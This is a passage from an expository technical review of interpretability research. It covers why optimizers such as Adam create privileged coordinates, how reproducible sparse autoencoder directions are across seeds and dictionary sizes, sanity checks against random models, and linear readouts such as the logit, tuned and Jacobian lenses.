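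Suppose the loss falls fastest when two weights change in the direction (3, 1). Gradient descent follows this direction whatever axes we use. Adam's first step divides each coordinate by its own size, so it moves along (1, 1). If we turn the axes 45 degrees clockwise, the steepest direction becomes (1.41, 2.83), which Adam again turns into (1, 1). On the original axes, this step is (1.41, 0), so Adam now changes only the first weight. The two Adam steps are 45 degrees apart, although the loss function is the same.

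This is why gradient descent shouldn't produce special coordinates in the residual stream. The initial weights are usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution, which has no preferred axes. If the updates have none either, each trained model is exactly as likely as any rotated version of it. A model whose largest features lie along coordinates would be possible but extremely improbable.

A 2024 experiment tested this directly by training a model of 12 million parameters on simple children's stories. The model's excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small batches of data. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is why nobody had tried this on a large model. *S2D* (2026) cites the result as evidence that the extreme sizes are artefacts of the optimizer. The experiment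 strongly supports that conclusion for small models, since only the optimizer changed.

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Large learning rates that adapt separately to each weight were crucial to producing outliers, and optimizers such as SOAP and Shampoo, which adapt along combinations of weights instead, reduced them. Normalization layers also contributed, so Adam is probably not the only cause.

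Adam does benefit from the usual coordinates, though. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameters. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports the same for a version of GPT-2 with 125 million parameters. The rotated models of Elhage and colleagues still learned well, but that experiment rotated only the stream and left each layer's weights in their usual axes. The GPT-2 experiment shuffled all the parameters before rotating them, so it mixed weights from different layers. Adam can benefit from keeping those weights apart even if no coordinate of the stream is special.

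Adam also breaks the symmetry between queries and keys. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. The two models in each pair initially computed exactly the same function, but one had its queries and keys rotated. Both were trained on the same data in the same order. To measure the effect of rounding errors, Singh also trained pairs that differed only by a tiny random change to the weights.

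With SGD, the rotated pairs stayed together to within rounding error. With Adam, they separated at the first step, by about ten thousand times as much as the pairs with the tiny change. At the end of training, their query-key products, which don't depend on the choice of axes, differed by 56 per cent. Under Adam, models that started as the same function had therefore reached different solutions because of a choice of axes that didn't affect the loss. When Singh replaced Adam's separate scales with a single scale for all weights, the effect disappeared.

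### What happens without Adam

An optimizer called Muon has recently replaced Adam for much of the training of some large models. Adam rescales each entry of a weight matrix separately, whereas Muon rescales the matrix as a whole. Any matrix of updates G can be written as USV', where U and V contain perpendicular directions and S contains the size of the update along each. Muon sets all these sizes to one, so its step is UV'. Rotating G to GR changes the step to UV'R, which is the original step with the same rotation applied. In Singh's experiments, Muon's rotated pairs drifted apart late in training, but no more than the pairs with the tiny change.

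*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 used Muon for pretraining, and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2 was trained with a variant of it. Engineers typically still use Adam or its variant AdamW for the embeddings, so pretraining with Muon doesn't guarantee that a model has no special coordinates.

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Switching the optimizer from Adam to Muon lowered excess kurtosis only from 1,819 to 1,575. Using Muon for the embeddings as well lowered it to 361, which is still very high.

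Park and colleagues removed the outliers with two more changes. They gave each normalization layer a single gain for all coordinates, and they added trainable matrices next to the embeddings that can spread large values over many coordinates. Excess kurtosis was 0.04 with Muon and both changes, but still at least 67 with Muon and only one of them. The researchers suggest that once outliers form anywhere in a network, they spread through the rest of it. A model trained on a trillion tokens with Muon and both changes also stayed free of outliers.

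These results complicate the claim that Adam is what makes some coordinates special. Elhage and colleagues had already trained a model with Adam and a single gain per layer and still found heavy tails. Park and colleagues show that replacing Adam with Muon isn't enough to prevent special coordinates either if the model keeps separate gains. Any step that treats coordinates separately may be enough to make some of them special, and most models are trained with several such steps.

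Evidence from other Muon models is mixed. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared models optimized with Adam and with Muon on eight benchmarks. Muon gave lower activation kurtosis on four, Adam gave slightly lower kurtosis on two, and the results were nearly equal on the other two.

Kurtosis shows that large values line up with coordinates, but not whether they are the same coordinates for every input. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) therefore measures separately how large the outliers are and whether they stay in fixed dimensions. We also can't use damage from quantization as a stand-in for kurtosis, because *Beyond Outliers* found that kurtosis fails to predict this damage across models trained with different optimizers.

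### Does a special coordinate mean something?

One way to find out what a coordinate does is to set it to zero. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) reports this test on the largest coordinate of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, at the input of the layers that mix information between tokens. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 15.66 to 448.70. Replacing the coordinate with its average value instead raised perplexity only to 16.89. The model therefore relied heavily on the coordinate being large, but its variation from token to token hardly mattered. The harm from deleting the coordinate is not enough reason to look for a concept in it.

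In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) make a better case that individual coordinates have meaning. They studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and looked for coordinates that are extreme on at least half of all inputs. Each model had between 4 and 38 such coordinates out of several thousand.

Setting the 36 outlier coordinates of Pythia, one of the models, to zero reduced its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0 to 34.3 per cent. Deleting the same number of random coordinates never changed any model's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. When only the 36 outliers were kept, Pythia was right 4.7 per cent of the time and predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 texts. The outliers seem to push the model towards very common words, which is a sensible default when it has no better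 guess. Consistent with this, deleting them made Pythia's predictions more varied, with 11,116 distinct tokens instead of 7,504.

This isn't true of every model. Gemma and OPT lost less than half a percentage point without their outliers, and in OPT the outliers' contributions to the scores nearly cancelled out. The deletion test also has the weakness we have just seen, because setting a coordinate to zero removes its constant part along with its variation. But Macocco and colleagues also found that the outlier coordinates of the unembedding matrix tend to be more closely related to word frequency than the others, which supports their interpretation.

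A special coordinate can therefore serve a function, but that function doesn't necessarily require a special coordinate. A rotated Pythia would favour common words just as much, but the directions responsible would no longer coincide with coordinates. Similarly, without quantization, the outlier-free model of Park and colleagues performed about as well as the model trained with Adam, which had outliers. After 100 billion training tokens, they averaged 41.4 and 41.5 per cent respectively on ten benchmarks.

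Some researchers use "privileged" for directions that don't depend on the coordinates. In a 2026 blog post, Guda studies how the rest of the residual stream is arranged around the unembedding vector of the token that a model predicts. This vector turns with the stream when we rotate the model, so it would be special even in a model trained with SGD. Guda found that it lies 84 to 87 degrees from the axes of greatest variance. A nearly perpendicular angle is unsurprising, because almost any two directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

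Guda also scrambled groups of directions while the models were generating text. Scrambling the directions with the most variance (after removing the prediction vector) changed the text at about the first token on average, while scrambling random directions changed it only after about 23 tokens. This shows that high-variance directions matter, but not that the prediction vector explains why, since scrambling high-variance directions also moves the activations much further than scrambling random ones.

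### Neurons and random mixtures of neurons

Hidden neurons differ because the nonlinearity does single them out. Researchers have long named them by looking at the inputs that activate them most. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues questioned this practice in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They collected the images that most activated individual neurons in image classifiers, and those that most activated random directions, which mix all the neurons of a layer. The images for a random direction seemed to share a feature, such as a shape or kind of object, just as the images for a single neuron did. They concluded that meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

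But people easily find a common theme in a handful of pictures, just as Armstrong and Soelberg easily named factors in random numbers. In *Network Dissection* (2017), David Bau and colleagues replaced this judgement with a measurement. They used images in which people had marked every pixel that belonged to a concept, such as a lamp or a dog. They counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if the regions where it was most active overlapped enough with the pixels marked for that concept.

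They then applied random rotations to a layer of 256 neurons in AlexNet, an early image network. The rotated layer contained the same information, and the later layers could have used it equally well after undoing the rotation. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. The number fell gradually as the rotation increased. This is good evidence that the neurons' axes were closer to human concepts than random axes were. It doesn't show that they were the best axes, because the comparison was only with random ones.

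It is also compatible with what Szegedy and colleagues saw, because a random mixture may respond most strongly to a few similar images without overlapping reliably with any concept across a whole dataset.

Davis Brown, Nikhil Vyas and Yamini Bansal separated two claims in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023). They found that networks can't in general undo an arbitrary rotation of their neurons, as the argument about ReLU would lead us to expect. But networks trained from different random starting points didn't settle on the same axes, even when they were very wide. An architecture can make the neurons' axes special without determining which features end up on them. (How well separately trained models agree is a question for later.)

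In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024), Meenakshi Khosla and colleagues compared responses in brains and in image and sound networks, using measures that depend on the choice of axes. If the axes were arbitrary, there would be no reason to expect individual response patterns to match. They found that both brains and networks consistently favoured certain axes, and that the networks' axes were partly aligned with the brain's. This is hard to explain as an accident of one training run, but the shared axes could reflect the natural images and sounds that both learned from.

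### Taking a neuron apart

Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, even if neurons are better units than random mixtures of neurons. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) try to separate these responses with ROTATE, a method that uses only the model's weights and no text.

A neuron's output weights form a vector w that the neuron adds to the stream when it is active. Multiplying w by the unembedding matrix U gives a score for each token, which shows which tokens the neuron promotes. If the neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the others, these scores have high kurtosis. When Avrahamy and colleagues checked this measure on neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts, the typical one had higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of random neurons from the same layers in one model, and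 95 per cent in another.

ROTATE looks for a vector v that has high kurtosis but still resembles w, by minimizing

L = −λ log(1 + K) + 1 − cos(w, v)

where K is the excess kurtosis of v's token scores and λ sets how much it counts. The method then hides the tokens that stand out most and repeats the search, up to 50 times. Each vector it finds is called a vocabulary channel. The same procedure works on the weights through which a neuron reads from the stream.

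Despite its name, ROTATE differs from factor rotation. Varimax turns all the axes together, so moving one moves the others. ROTATE turns a single vector, which can reach any other vector of the same length, so the rotation itself rules out almost nothing. The term that rewards similarity to w keeps the method from returning the same few high-kurtosis directions for every neuron.

The results are still better than the obvious alternatives. For each channel, a language model wrote a description, then some texts that matched it and some that didn't. The channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others.

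| | ROTATE | Best sparse autoencoder baseline | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% |
| Llama, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% |

Fewer than half of the channels in Gemma passed, so many of the descriptions are unreliable. The sparse autoencoders were also at a disadvantage because their developers had trained them to describe the stream rather than individual neurons.

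Avrahamy and colleagues then removed single channels from a neuron's weights. On the reading side, the neuron stopped responding to the texts assigned to that channel but responded almost normally to others. Removing a channel was bound to affect its own texts more, because the researchers had assigned each text to the channel it matched best, but the method did not guarantee that responses to other texts would stay almost normal. On the writing side, removing a channel made its own tokens 87 to 90 per cent less frequent in text decoded from the neuron, while removing a different channel made them slightly more frequent.

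The channels are also fairly stable. Four runs from different random starting points found similar channels, with an average cosine of 0.9 between matched pairs. Rotating the residual stream rotates w and U together and leaves the token scores unchanged, so the special coordinates that Adam creates can't bias ROTATE's results.

It does depend on a different set of axes, the model's vocabulary. A neuron that detects something no small group of tokens expresses, such as a grammatical relation or a position in a list, may not have any high-kurtosis channels. If it has none, the search would still return the most word-like directions near w.

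## Do sparse autoencoders find a model's own directions?

A popular explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things is superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. If this happens, no rotation can give every concept its own axis, because a basis for a 1,280-dimensional space has only 1,280 axes.

### More directions than dimensions

Suppose a network with two dimensions represents three concepts, using directions 120 degrees apart. If one concept is active with strength 1, the activation has a dot product of 1 with that concept's direction and −0.5 with each of the others. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If two concepts are active with strength 1, the dot product with each of their directions is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are equally active, they cancel out and the activation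 is zero, the same as when none is active.

So superposition works well only if few concepts are active at once. It also gets easier in high dimensions. Two random directions in 1,280 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so there is room for many thousands of directions that barely interfere with each other.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues popularized the hypothesis that activations in language models have this form:

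x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here the f's are the directions of concepts, the a's are their strengths, and m is much larger than the number of dimensions. Most of the strengths are zero for any given input. A list of more directions than dimensions is called an overcomplete dictionary. It is not a basis, because different sets of strengths can describe the same activation. In the two-dimensional example, the three directions add up to zero, so the strengths (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) describe the same activation. The usual rule for choosing between such descriptions is to use as few directions as possible.

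### Sparsity as the new simple structure

A sparse autoencoder tries to learn the dictionary from activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths z, and its decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one learned direction. In the original version, training minimizes the average over many activations of

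L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the active directions, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Researchers usually fix the length of every column at one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the columns longer and the strengths smaller.

In the earlier example with the points (3, 0) and (0, 2), the reconstruction error is zero on both sets of axes, but the strengths add up to 5 on the original axes and 7.07 on the turned ones. Strengths can't be negative, so the turned dictionary needs an extra direction for the −1.41, but its total is still 7.07. The penalty therefore selects the original axes, "formal" and "polite".

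Sparse autoencoders use sparsity to choose among possible sets of directions, much as factor analysis used simple structure to choose among possible sets of factors. Sparsity applies to the strengths of the directions in each activation, whereas simple structure applies to the loadings of each test. Using either criterion to find the true structure means assuming that this structure is simple in the way the criterion rewards.

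Newer versions enforce sparsity differently. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each direction.

The directions a sparse autoencoder learns are the model's own only if activations are sums of a few fixed directions. The true dictionary must also be unique, which the theorems discussed earlier guarantee only under strict conditions, and training must find it. The structure must also come from what the model learned rather than from the input text. We can test some of these conditions by checking whether a second training run of the autoencoder finds the same directions, whether a larger dictionary adds to a smaller one without replacing it, and whether random controls do clearly worse.

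### What changes with the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Each had 32,768 directions. The two trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. An algorithm then paired the directions of one autoencoder one to one with those of the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. A direction counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder columns gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

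In one comparison by Paulo and Belrose, two autoencoders trained on the same model shared only 42 per cent of their directions. For an autoencoder with 131,000 directions on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the directions in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

Even 30 per cent is far more than chance. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) applied a random rotation to one of two dictionaries before comparing them, and no pair reached 0.7. But directions that don't recur can look as convincing as those that do. One direction that Paulo and Belrose found responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict quite accurately where it was active.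 The direction paired with it in the other run responded to fragments of words, and the cosine between the two was only 0.10.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 to estimate how often each direction reappears across runs. With 64 active directions per token, 52 per cent of the directions reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Removing stable directions damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable directions also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. So a typical dictionary has a reproducible core that matters most for reconstruction and prediction, and a remainder that varies by chance between runs.

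How large that remainder is depends on the type of autoencoder:

| Type | Active directions | Variance explained | Directions in at least 95% of runs | Directions in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |

In the last two rows, TopK and JumpReLU explain the same share of the variance, but TopK has three times as many unstable directions, so some of the instability must come from the autoencoder rather than from GPT-2. With more training, the unstable share in the main TopK setting fell, then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

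A method can also give stable results that are wrong, as varimax did on Thurstone's boxes. An autoencoder would do the same if its objective pushed every run towards the same mistake.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should routinely measure consistency between runs and design autoencoders to achieve it. They measure consistency as the average cosine between matched directions, which reached 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on Pythia 160M after a search for the most consistent settings. This is compatible with the 42 per cent, since an average cosine and a share above a threshold are different quantities, and Song and colleagues used a dictionary half the size. Consistency also varied widely, from 0.51 for the least frequently active directions to 0.96 for the most frequently active.

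Song and colleagues found TopK autoencoders more consistent than standard ReLU ones, but the other two seed studies found the reverse. This may be partly because the standard autoencoder Song and colleagues used had many rarely active directions, which lowered its average consistency.

Newer work follows the recommendation to report consistency. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) evaluates a different dictionary method on both reconstruction and agreement between seeds. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every stability score with the score of random dictionaries. In its tests with limited training data and compute, reconstruction could seem to have converged while the directions from different runs were barely more similar than random ones.

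### Is this the rotation problem again?

When a direction from one run doesn't reappear in another, the second run may have missed that part of the space or covered it with different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues think the latter often happens. They found that the unstable directions from one run lie largely in the subspace spanned by the unstable directions from another.

To show how this could happen, they built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions. Eighty of these could point anywhere in the space, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was easier to recover. This is a small example of factor rotation, because many different sets of directions describe a crowded plane about equally well.

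It's less clear that this explains what happens in GPT-2. The unstable directions there have an effective dimension of over 450, around 60 per cent of the whole space. Two sets of directions can share a subspace that large without having much else in common.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) propose a related explanation. Some concepts, such as days of the week, temperatures and colours, lie along curves or curved surfaces. An autoencoder can capture a circle with a few directions that span its plane, or with many directions that each respond to one stretch of the circle. The circle can be divided into stretches in many equally good ways, so different seeds should give different dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders tend to mix the two strategies, which makes the curve hard to see in any single direction.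 They conclude that many negative findings reflect a mismatch between single directions and curved concepts. This is a good defence of the claim that autoencoders preserve real structure, but it requires abandoning the claim that each direction is a natural unit.

In Pythia 70M, Lim and colleagues found that directions with close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to recur across runs. Crowding predicted this stability better than any of the five other statistics they tried, including how often a direction was active. They had expected the opposite, which would have been more evidence for free rotation. They reasoned that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while in a crowded region different runs could find different directions.

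A direction in a crowded region might find a match only because another direction is always nearby. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when the matched directions were active. Their activation strengths had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. So at least in this model, individual directions in crowded regions seem to recur, and free rotation within those regions can't be the main source of instability.

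The number of directions active per token mattered even more. With 64 active, 64 per cent of the directions were stable across three seeds, but with 256 active, only 3 per cent were. Most directions in the 256-active dictionaries were almost never active, but even among the active ones only 16 per cent were stable.

### Larger dictionaries split and recombine

The researcher also has to choose the size of the dictionary. Earlier work had shown that a direction can split into several as the dictionary grows. In one case, a direction that responded to base64 text split into three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Splitting would be harmless if larger dictionaries only drew finer distinctions.

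In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 directions. They inserted directions from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Directions that resembled nothing in the smaller autoencoder (a cosine below 0.7) tended to reduce the error, so they contained information that the smaller one had missed. In the step from 768 to 1,536 directions, 657 of the 1,536 were in this group, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

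The remaining directions overlapped with old ones, and adding them usually increased the error unless those old ones were removed. Some were finer versions of a single old direction, but others resembled several old directions, as if the larger dictionary had merged them.

We rely on the sparsity rule to find the model's own directions, but it can favour merging directions that the model keeps separate. Suppose a model represents colour and shape separately, with three values of each. Six directions are enough, and a blue square activates two of them. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has strength 1, their strengths add up to a penalty of 2. A dictionary with nine directions, one for each combination, can describe the same activation equally well with one "blue square" direction of strength 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41.

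To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a first one. It described each direction with about four items from a dictionary of 2,304. A direction for Albert Einstein broke down into items for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a direction's items, a language model picked the right direction from five options 73 per cent of the time.

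The second autoencoder explained 55 per cent of the variance of the original directions. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random items would explain only about 5 per cent, so the breakdown isn't due to chance. But the other 45 per cent is unexplained, and the Einstein direction may well contain something specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, and are unsure whether a single correct set of units exists.

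### Transformers that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) examined what sparse autoencoders find in models that have learned nothing. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model described each direction from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the direction.

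The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored noticeably lower in the smallest. As a further control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced each word's vector with new random noise every time the word occurred. With this change, the scores fell almost to chance.

This control suggests that the other results came from the text itself. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for that word, and a person can name it correctly, without the network having learned anything. Directions from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

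Like Armstrong and Soelberg's experiment, Heap and colleagues' result shows that a good name for a direction is weak evidence that the direction is the model's own. They don't claim that sparse autoencoders miss what trained models learn. According to a comment on the forum post *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted the result but thought it was partly due to how the descriptions were produced and scored. In chess, where the input has no words for useful concepts, Adam Karvonen and colleagues had already found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

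Stability across seeds distinguishes a trained model from a random one better than descriptions of the directions do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, few directions remained stable, but the descriptions could still score well.

### Dictionaries that have learned little

Another control keeps the trained language model but restricts what the autoencoder can learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used three such restrictions. One fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, another let each direction move only slightly from a random start (to a cosine of at least 0.8 with it), and the third fixed the encoder at random values. These are the results for one type of autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

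| | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing accuracy measures how well the single best direction predicts a concept, such as a text's sentiment. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing the strengths of directions can alter one fact about a subject without altering others.

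The probing results are the most worrying, because with 73,728 random directions to choose from, at least one will match almost any concept to some extent. Finding a direction that predicts a concept is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found one of the model's own directions.

Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance than the restricted ones in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the restricted autoencoders match the fully trained ones is therefore too strong.

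The most successful restriction also allows more learning than it seems to. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real concept's direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Unrelated directions in this space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so these dictionaries could contain approximate versions of the right directions. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a cosine of 0.31, and the editing score dropped only to 0.68, so approximate directions may be enough to score well on this test.

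The benchmarks may also be at fault. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited a standard set of tests and found that researchers shouldn't use two of them at all. Others gave noisy results even when rerun on the same autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) found that all 15 dictionaries beat a random control in a causal test on an astronomy model, but changing only the seed could move the result by 18 percentage points.

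Korznikov and colleagues also ran an experiment whose results are harder to dismiss, because the true directions were known. They generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while the closely related BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200 yet still explained 67 per cent of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is realistic, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the three other types recovered between 7 and 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common directions.

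The types other than TopK learned a wrong dictionary that reconstructed the data fairly well. Ambiguity in the data doesn't explain this, because any 40 random directions in 100 dimensions are linearly independent, which means a combination of 20 directions has only one sparse description. TopK's success also shows that training can find the right dictionary.

### Regions instead of directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, abandon the single global dictionary. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers, divides activation space into up to 32,000 overlapping regions and fits a separate factor model in each one. An activation in region k is

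x = μₖ + Wₖz + e

where μₖ is the centre of the region, Wₖ holds ten loading vectors, z holds the activation's scores on the ten factors, and e is noise. Apart from the added centre, this is the psychologists' model. In Llama 3.1 8B, one region covers films, with factors that separate genres. Another covers the word "National" in its various uses.

This suits curved concepts, because a chain of small flat regions can follow a curve. Moving an activation towards a centre usually steered the model better than adding a sparse autoencoder's direction, typically scoring about twice as high for coherent, on-topic text.

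But each region has the same rotation problem, because its ten factors can be rotated through 45 independent angles. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the meaningful object is the subspace the loadings span. They still had a language model label the two ends of individual loadings. It rarely used the "no pattern" option, but rotated loadings would probably have been just as easy to label.

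The model assumes that the scores within a region are Gaussian, which is the case where data can't determine the axes. If the real scores have heavy tails, varimax or ICA could find a rotation. Rotating the loadings doesn't move the regions' centres, but the centres do depend on how many regions the researcher chooses. In Gemma, a larger number produced more regions for specific words and fewer for broad themes.

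### The wrong directions or the wrong level of detail?

Song and colleagues simulated data made from 80 directions and trained autoencoders with room for 160. The best matches to the true directions had an average cosine of 0.95, but the average between runs with different seeds was 0.77. Each run found nearly all the true directions and filled its spare places differently. So a low overlap between two dictionaries doesn't show that either has missed the model's directions. It does count against the individual directions that fail to recur, because nothing distinguishes them from the arbitrary extras.

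The results with random weights and random dictionaries mainly weaken the evidence people had offered for the directions, which was good descriptions and benchmark scores. The recovery experiment by Korznikov and colleagues is stronger evidence against the directions themselves, because most of the dictionaries were wrong. It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, because real concepts, unlike those in the experiment, aren't random directions that occur independently.

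Splitting, by contrast, is evidence only against the idea that there is one correct level of detail. If a small dictionary has one direction for chemical elements and a larger one has a direction for each element, both can be accurate, just as a map of countries doesn't contradict a map of provinces.

A merged direction may or may not be one that the model itself uses. If later layers respond to "Einstein" differently than to "German", "famous" and "scientist" together, the larger dictionary has found a real unit. If they respond only to the parts, the Einstein direction is a product of the sparsity penalty. The autoencoder's objective is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the activations and not on what later layers do with them.

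## How much does the meaning depend on the readout and on how angles are measured?

A sparse autoencoder learns directions from activations alone, so someone has to find a word for each direction. Vocabulary readouts take these words from the model's list of tokens. They replace the layers after an activation with something simpler, then calculate a score for every token. Different replacements often give different words for the same activation.

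### Three ways to turn an activation into words

Let h be the activation for one token at some middle layer. To predict the next token, the model passes h through the remaining layers, normalizes the result and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order.

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, leaves out the remaining layers:

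logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing. This is a reasonable approximation near the end of the network, but in earlier layers a concept may lie along a different direction from the one the unembedding matrix W_U uses for the corresponding token. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier findings that the logit lens favours some tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails completely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

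In 2023, Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b))

Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b until the output matches the model's actual prediction as closely as possible.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from researchers at Anthropic. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also use one matrix per layer, but they calculate it from the model's slopes instead of training it:

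1. Run the model on a prompt, and pick a position t at layer ℓ and the same or a later position t′ at the final layer.
2. Calculate how much each coordinate of the final activation would change if each coordinate of h rose by a tiny amount. This table of slopes is called the Jacobian.
3. Average the Jacobians over all such pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts.
4. Multiply h by the average, then normalize and apply W_U as usual.

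In symbols,

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]
J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where E stands for the average. The matrix W_U J_ℓ has one row per token, which is that token's J-lens vector. The dot product of this vector with h gives the token's score, up to normalization. Because the average includes later positions, a high-scoring word may be one that the model is disposed to say eventually rather than next.

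### Fitted lines and average slopes

The tuned lens and the J-lens both replace the later layers with a linear map, but they can produce different readouts even in a simple case. Suppose a coordinate s is 1 when a text is about spiders and 0 otherwise. The later layers copy s to a final coordinate for "spider" and add 2 to a final coordinate for "eight" whenever s is above 0.5. The final activation is therefore (1, 2) for texts about spiders and (0, 0) for the rest.

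A line fitted to these two points gives "eight" a score of 2 and "spider" a score of 1 when s = 1. The average slope ranks "spider" higher, because a tiny change in s doesn't flip the switch, so the slope is 1 for "spider" and 0 for "eight".

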